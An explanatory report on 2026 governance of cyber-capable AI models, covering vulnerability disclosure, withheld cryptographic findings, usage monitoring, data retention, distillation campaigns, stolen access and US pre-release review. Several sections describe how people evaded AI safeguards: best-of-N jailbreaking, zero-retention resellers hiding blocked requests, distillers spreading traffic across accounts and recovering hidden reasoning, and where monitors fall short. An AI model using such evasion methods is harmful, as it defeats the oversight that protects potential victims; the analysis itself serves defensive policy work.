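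About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the revealed findings with the headline numbers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, but its detailed ledger showed 202. Another 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which is predictable when reports wait in a long queue. Anthropic later explained in *About this dashboard* (2026) that some totals fell in November because many reports had turned out to be duplicates.

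Slow repairs would matter less if attackers were slow too. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited did not grow from a year earlier. That is mildly encouraging, but it covers only the first months after Glasswing began. It could also be because many of the new flaws were of little use to attackers, in which case fixing them first achieved less than the totals imply.

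### Hospitals, utilities and volunteer maintainers

A small hospital benefits from Glasswing mainly by installing updates that fix flaws in the software it uses, such as its browser and operating system. This is probably the best argument for starting with large software makers, since Mozilla's 271 fixes reach every Firefox user who updates. These updates do much less for a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates, or with insecure passwords and network settings.

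Few small organisations would have qualified for Glasswing themselves. Anthropic added healthcare and water organisations in June, but a single rural hospital or town water system serves far fewer than 100 million people. In August, nearly five months after Glasswing began, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) named hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk.

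OpenAI's subsidies address this more directly. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. It reports that teams used the support to check their code and settings, develop patches and confirm the fixes without interrupting the water supply. Whether flaws get fixed is a better measure than the number of licences given out, but OpenAI didn't say how many systems took part or how many flaws they fixed. A utility with one overworked IT employee can't do much with a list of 200 flaws, so hands-on help may matter more than access.

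Volunteer maintainers have had the most mixed experience. They get free reports on flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden for decades, but they also have to deal with those reports. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly, without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for them that way. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of all 5,087 reports. Reports can also waste their time. Garrity recalls that only one of Mythos's five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a real vulnerability.

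The donations are meant to ease this, as is Anthropic's partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, which helps maintainers process reports. In June the Atlantic Council, a think tank, observed that open-source projects and the companies supporting them were shifting effort away from finding flaws. Differential access would help maintainers more if the early group supplied tested patches along with the reports. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to write patches, though a maintainer still has to review each patch before it goes into the project.

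### What the chosen firms gain

Early access probably gives the chosen firms some commercial advantage. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, were launch partners in both Glasswing and Daybreak. They could test their products against a frontier model, and learn how to use it, before competitors without access could. They can also sell access through OpenAI's partner programme.

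The size of the advantage is much less clear. When Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release, its customers became safer, but that doesn't show it won business from competitors. Several Glasswing partners, such as Google and Microsoft, were already among the largest companies in the world, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a few months' access from their other advantages.

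The advantage is also hard to avoid, because the thousands of customers that make a security vendor a good choice also put it in a position to profit. Developers could reduce the advantage by admitting competing vendors at the same time, keeping the exclusive period short and requiring partners to publish what they learn. Glasswing's expansion helped with the first two, but Glasswing's information-sharing rule was weak.

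Developers also benefit. Glasswing's credits introduced large companies to a model they would later have to pay for, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public by September. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. These benefits don't mean that developers invented the danger, but they are a reason to have someone else check who gets access and why.

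### Telling the government first

In the second half of the year, the companies also had to decide what to do with newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. Most earlier findings were programming mistakes, but these attacks exploited weaknesses in the algorithms themselves, or in simplified versions of them.

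One attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to prove who they are. Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other attack made it 200 to 800 times faster to break a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but was still far too slow to use.

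Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies. In July it published both attacks in full. Publishing them was fairly safe because nobody used HAWK in real systems and the full AES cipher was unaffected. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks and also gathers foreign intelligence, urged the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other US cyber offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

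On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

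This secrecy is easier to justify than it would be for an ordinary software flaw, because a network operator can replace an old algorithm without knowing how to break it, whereas a maintainer has to know what a flaw is to repair it. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA issued guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Operators could therefore start work, while attackers got much less help than a published attack would have given them.

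The partial disclosure still caused much confusion. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted the NSA's more alarming description of the same discoveries. The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but not imminent, but few readers could have worked that out. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge the threat, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. Anthropic had added to the confusion by announcing a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum methods two days before the NSA's warning. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical, and the companies later said it was unrelated to the withheld weaknesses.

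Commentators disagreed about how much to say publicly. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break the systems people use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and wanted NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government rather than the NSA. This seems compatible with keeping the attack method secret. Independent experts could have told the public how urgent the problem was, and they would be more credible than the NSA, whose intelligence work can benefit from weak encryption.

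Telling one government first also leaves out most defenders. A foreign hospital can follow the same public advice, but it won't know which of its systems to replace first. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, delay also puts more messages at risk, because someone who records encrypted messages now may be able to read them later.

### Withholding a finding and withholding a model

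A finding is a particular piece of information, such as the location of a flaw or a method of attack. A model can produce many findings, including ones that its developer hasn't thought to look for. A developer can share findings while withholding the model, or do the reverse.

In July Anthropic published the HAWK attack while keeping Mythos Preview restricted. Cryptographers could check the result, but most people couldn't use the model to look for other attacks. A developer can also do the reverse, selling a model that can find flaws while keeping secret the unpatched flaws it has already found. The secrecy protects people only if customers don't find the same flaws.

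A developer can set a deadline for revealing a software flaw, because the flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people have installed the fix. There is no equivalent date for releasing a model, because the model can keep finding new flaws after defenders have fixed the old ones.

In December Anthropic and OpenAI withheld both. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Since two companies had found weaknesses independently, a third might too. If either company releases a comparable model before most of the world has replaced the vulnerable algorithms, its safeguards will have to stop customers from rediscovering the withheld findings.

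## Monitoring use and withdrawing access

A developer that hosts its model can monitor users after granting them access, and can later withdraw that access. It can log requests and answers, link activity across sessions or accounts, limit how many requests an account can send, have staff review suspicious accounts, and suspend them.

Linking sessions makes the evidence against a user much stronger. In the earlier example, where classifiers flagged about 5% of harmless sessions, a single flag was very weak evidence. If those errors were independent, a harmless user would have about a one in 90 million chance of being flagged in at least ten of 20 sessions. But they aren't independent. A penetration tester does similar work every day and might trigger the classifiers in all 20 sessions. A history of flags therefore separates attackers from novelists fairly well, but not from security professionals,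 so a reviewer still needs to know who the user is and what they have permission to do.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Someone planning to hack a company might ask about a weakness in its software in one conversation, and later ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters this example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either question could easily be innocent, and although the two together look more like a plan, a defender might also ask both.

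Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the same request until one gets through. Hundreds of near-identical blocked requests are easy to spot in a log.

Fraud can be even harder to detect in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the supposed members. During two weeks in April, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

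### The 30-day rule

Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days on its Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. The change affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. These businesses had to either stay on older models or turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new ones, even through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

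The rule came with several privacy protections. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything except safety. Its staff can't read conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at anything an automated system flags. Each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. For customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds, the data stays with the cloud provider.

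OpenAI kept offering zero data retention (ZDR) but warned in April that customers who used it, especially through another company's platform, might face limits on its more permissive cyber models. A permissive model refuses fewer requests, so its developer depends more on catching misuse afterwards.

Some people have used zero data retention (ZDR) to hide how they use a model. In May, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a ZDR service to conceal the scientists' requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through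 ZDR partners.

### The objections of firms with confidential data

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had trouble adopting the new models under the 30-day rule, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of the reasons. A company that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so even a careful Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to read it.

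Anthropic's investigations give firms another reason to worry. The company wrote in September that researchers using Claude inadvertently disclose secrets containing "valuable defensive information", and it shared findings from some cases with governments. Those cases involved users it had banned, but a law firm could reasonably ask what would happen to a client's secrets if a classifier flagged them by mistake.

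Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular, and in an August risk report it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt the same policy. OpenAI didn't adopt it, and on 19 August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

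Within two weeks Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of it for serious misuse and stolen credentials. These systems send any flags to the customer's own staff. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and in the meantime let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for internal business. The real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. It covers only Fable models, so Mythos customers remain under the 30-day rule.

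These systems should work well when someone steals an honest customer's password or one of its employees misuses the model. They are weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because Anthropic's flags would then go to the people it is trying to catch. Keeping each customer's data in a separate cloud also makes it harder to connect activity across several organisations. OpenAI receives a signal it can act on, but may have to decide whether to suspend a customer without seeing what the customer did. Much therefore depends on how carefully the companies choose eligible customers. Willing adds that customers should still ask whether the provider keeps metadata and safety signals, and which countries' authorities could access the servers.

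### How distillation works

Distillation is the form of misuse where linking requests matters most. A company that wants to copy a model's skill at, say, programming proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It writes a large number of programming tasks and sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher.
2. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and removes the poor ones.
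3. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the teacher's answer when given the same task.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the student then learns from the grades through reinforcement learning.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and that academics commonly distil models for research. Anthropic objects to companies distilling models covertly, on a large scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts.

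It has published two sets of figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns in February, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. The September report covered seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
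| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | – | No figure; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The periods differ, so the table doesn't show which company was copying fastest. Estimates have also changed quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The September figure is about five times as high for a partly overlapping period.

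All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on China. But US agencies have also made the accusation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. They named five of the companies in the table and a sixth, StepFun. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation as "pure slander". The counts are better evidence of large-scale copying than of how much the copiers gained. Some of the traffic also served other purposes. Moonshot, for example, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model.

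Distillation can also undermine safeguards on particular subjects. The distilled model doesn't inherit the original's classifiers, and Anthropic's research found that it can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Blocking every request to write an exploit wouldn't prevent this if the copier could collect enough ordinary programming answers.

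### Detecting copying

Copiers can evade a cap on each account's requests by spreading them across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which might stand out. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, less than many people send in ordinary use.

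Detection relies on what accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic also looks at network addresses and prompts. One typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A student might type that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain as innocent use.

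Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban all of that organisation's accounts together. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. To make its answers less useful for training, Claude gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic has been adding further protections.

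Better safeguards on one model can push companies trying to copy it towards another. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that limiting access helps. SenseTime's approach of buying transcripts of other people's conversations is harder to stop, because it doesn't require a Claude account that Anthropic could suspend.

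### Resold and stolen access

Suspending an account works best when only one person uses it. Resellers undermine this by buying or faking accounts in bulk and selling access to people the developer would turn away. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

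A single account can also hide many people. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer had used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A reviewer who assumed the account belonged to one user would have found its history very confusing.

Criminals also steal access from legitimate customers. In one case, attackers stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests came through a genuine customer's account, so identity checks at sign-up could not have helped. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off the attackers but can also interrupt the customer's business until the customer replaces the key.

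Stolen keys can support serious attacks. According to Anthropic, one politically motivated hacker used them to sustain attacks on several victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. All the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report used Claude models less capable than Fable or Mythos.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group used Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most restricted release, without authorization on the day it was announced. They got in by combining a contractor's access with information from an earlier data leak. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic investigated and initially found no evidence that the incident had affected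 its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. But the leak reportedly went through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the incident doesn't show that. The two weeks of continuous use are a more worrying sign about monitoring, because Anthropic could have been expected to notice strangers using a model it had given to only about 50 organisations.

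### Why stolen weights are worse

Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, although headlines called this a leak. Every request still had to go to a server, so Anthropic could cut the group off once it found the route. A developer can't control weights once they are stolen or published, because it has no account to suspend. Police who seize one copy of stolen weights can't be sure it is the only one.

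The main difference between Fable, the public model, and Mythos, the restricted one, is Fable's classifiers. A thief would avoid these classifiers, so stealing Fable would amount to stealing Mythos. Every server that runs Fable therefore needs security good enough for Mythos, even if its customers use it only for routine tasks.

When a cloud provider sells access to a model and runs it on its own machines, those machines hold a working copy of the weights. The developer's security then also depends on the provider's administrators, contractors and software. Vetting customers more carefully can't make up for weak security at the provider.

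Developers can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave a machine. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the machine can send out no more than 1 gigabyte an hour, copying them would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Text answers take up far less space, so customers might never notice the limit. An insider who can change the limit or carry out a disk could still steal the weights, so the developer and its cloud providers also need to restrict who can access the machines and require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights.

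## Government review before release

Developers set most of the rules on who can use their models, but since June 2026 the US government has asked to examine the most capable models before release and to help choose their first users. It does so under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Participation is officially voluntary. Lawyers, legislators and developers disagree about whether a company can refuse in practice, and the White House hasn't published the rules that might settle the argument.

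### What the order set up

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full order. It gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a review with four parts:

1. Agencies run a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a covered frontier model.
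3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, which get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also doesn't cover what happens if the government finds something alarming late in the review. Officials can examine the model, but the order gives them no power to stop its release.

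The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. Anthropic's own thresholds cover biological risks but largely leave out cyber ones.

Giving the decision to the NSA makes sense technically, since few other agencies know as much about hacking. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful for that. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how the government may use the models it receives, and leaves the agencies to write them.

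Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One provides that nothing in the review section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials can't use the order to punish a developer that skips the review. The other provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a hospital that officials leave off the partner list can't sue under it.

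Trump had planned to sign a more demanding draft of the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the two versions, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Within days, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

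### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm vulnerabilities, coordinate scanning so that organisations don't interfere with each other, and prioritise patches. Project Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws had shown the need for such a body.

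The government launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). That was 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House said it was already receiving intelligence on vulnerabilities and prioritising patches, as reported in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

The law firm K&L Gates pointed out in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that members have no duty to report flaws, and that it was unclear what obligations, if any, they would take on. It also inferred from the Treasury's statements that the early focus would be on financial institutions. That focus suits the Treasury, which already works with banks. But large banks were among the first organisations to get restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so rural hospitals and local utilities have more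 to gain. A separate part of the order names both and directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help such operators get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 customers

In late June, while the government was still designing its review process, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. They were the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant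 part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to roughly 20 customers, without naming them. Published accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which may mean just that officials received a list. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) described a model that only customers approved by the administration could use. O'Brien's account fits better with Bloomberg's report that officials approved access customer by customer.

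On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that he hoped for a wider release within a couple of weeks.

A 12-day delay does little harm to most customers. It probably harmed security teams more, because limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 customers left nearly all the vetted defenders in OpenAI's programme waiting. OpenAI objected to making the process a long-term default partly on the grounds that it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as from ordinary users and businesses.

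### Who approves the partner lists

In July, the government's role in choosing partners seemed to become permanent. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) summarised the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writing that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now required government approval, although the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

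Both accounts could be accurate. A company might join voluntarily and then find that officials make the final decision about who is on its list. The order says developers can "collaborate" with the government on selecting partners, but it doesn't explain what happens when they disagree.

According to Quartz (2026), CNBC's source also expected Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse, to become a central body that decides which partners get access to new models. The order gives it no such role, and K&L Gates still treated the clearinghouse and the model review as separate at the end of July. If the source was right, the same body would receive reports of unfixed flaws and decide who gets the best tools for finding more. That might help it direct the tools where they are most needed. It would also give companies a reason to join the clearinghouse that has little to do with fixing software.

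### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August, a White House official said that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff from more than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

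The companies couldn't scan or photograph the document. A month later they were still working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gave these details:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
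- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

This definition doesn't quite match the order. The order's benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could include biological weapons and many other threats. The order also makes no exception for open models. A source told Axios in September that the definition more or less amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The companies at the meeting probably do know, but a smaller developer catching up with them might not.

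The limits on employees' access could matter a good deal if they apply to the developer's own staff. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, read them that way and noted that earlier governance proposals had often neglected companies' internal use of unreleased models. But officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Staff could therefore have used a model for months before the review began, and a pause of up to 30 days at the end would do little to reduce the risks of internal use.

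When a developer submits a model late, the government can test the same safeguards that customers will encounter, but the developer has little time to change anything before the planned launch. Delaying the launch would be expensive, so both sides also have a reason to settle for small fixes.

### The case for secrecy and the attempts to end it

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

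Secrecy is easiest to defend for the tests. Attackers could learn from a published test which skills the government worries about most, and developers could train a model to score just under the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepted that some technical detail should stay classified. It proposed that officials still publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers could tell whether to expect a review. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the name of the reviewing office or the criteria for choosing partners, because nobody could use either to cheat on a test.

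Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that the group also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. A week later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was also calling for publication.

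The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and no public version seems to have appeared since. In *The Many Open Questions*, published that day by the national security law publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In August, it was already unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment on this, and Britain didn't respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

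### Whether this is licensing

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before acting, lets officials refuse it, and penalizes companies that act without it. The order does none of these things, but critics argue that the government's actions in June did all three in practice.

In an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. He regards this as an implicit threat to every later model. In his view, the limited preview and later clearance of GPT-5.6 then made government approval a normal part of a release.

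*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June, takes much the same view. When Trump signed the order, its author had argued that it really established involuntary licensing, and thought the Fable and GPT-5.6 restrictions had confirmed this. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance". She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model poses a national security risk.

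The administration can point to the order's text, which explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Skadden found no penalty in the order for companies that stay out, but expected that they might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. The administration also has a substantive argument that a model able to find and exploit flaws in critical systems could do serious damage before anyone discovers that its safeguards are weak. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington about Mythos, but accepted that there was "some truth" to the worry about the model's cyber capabilities.

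The history of GPT-5.6 gives the administration some further support. OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. But OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Altman publicly announced the limited preview as "bad news" and told staff it was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

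No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the August framework, so nobody has tested whether refusal would bring a penalty. Anthropic's experience in June is weak evidence, because that dispute concerned a reported jailbreak and predated the framework. Even so, a company deciding whether to refuse has to consider what the Commerce Department could do next. "Licensing" seems a fair description of how releases worked in June and July for the handful of developers with the most capable models, but it is less clear how well it describes what has happened since.

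An informal system is also hard to challenge in court. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But when a company agrees to a request, there may be no formal decision for a court to review. Customers who lose access because of the agreement are even less able to challenge it.

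### Objections to how the government decides

Many critics object less to government review than to the lack of published rules for it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", with no law, process or oversight. She has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian-led federal body in charge. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic.

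In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order contained most of what a workable system needs and that its main fault was making participation optional. Although the government restricted Anthropic more severely than any other company, Anthropic also supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, according to Yicai. By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. In 2023, the Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release.

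Conner argues that under secret rules, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, because OpenAI named none of its 20 customers and the government has published no list of trusted partners.

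### Smaller and open-weight developers

Companies with less advanced systems will probably never go through the review. That saves them time, but some worry about how customers will interpret this. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one the government has examined, even if the other is less dangerous and needed no examination. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would strengthen the position of closed, "government-approved" models. Some companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

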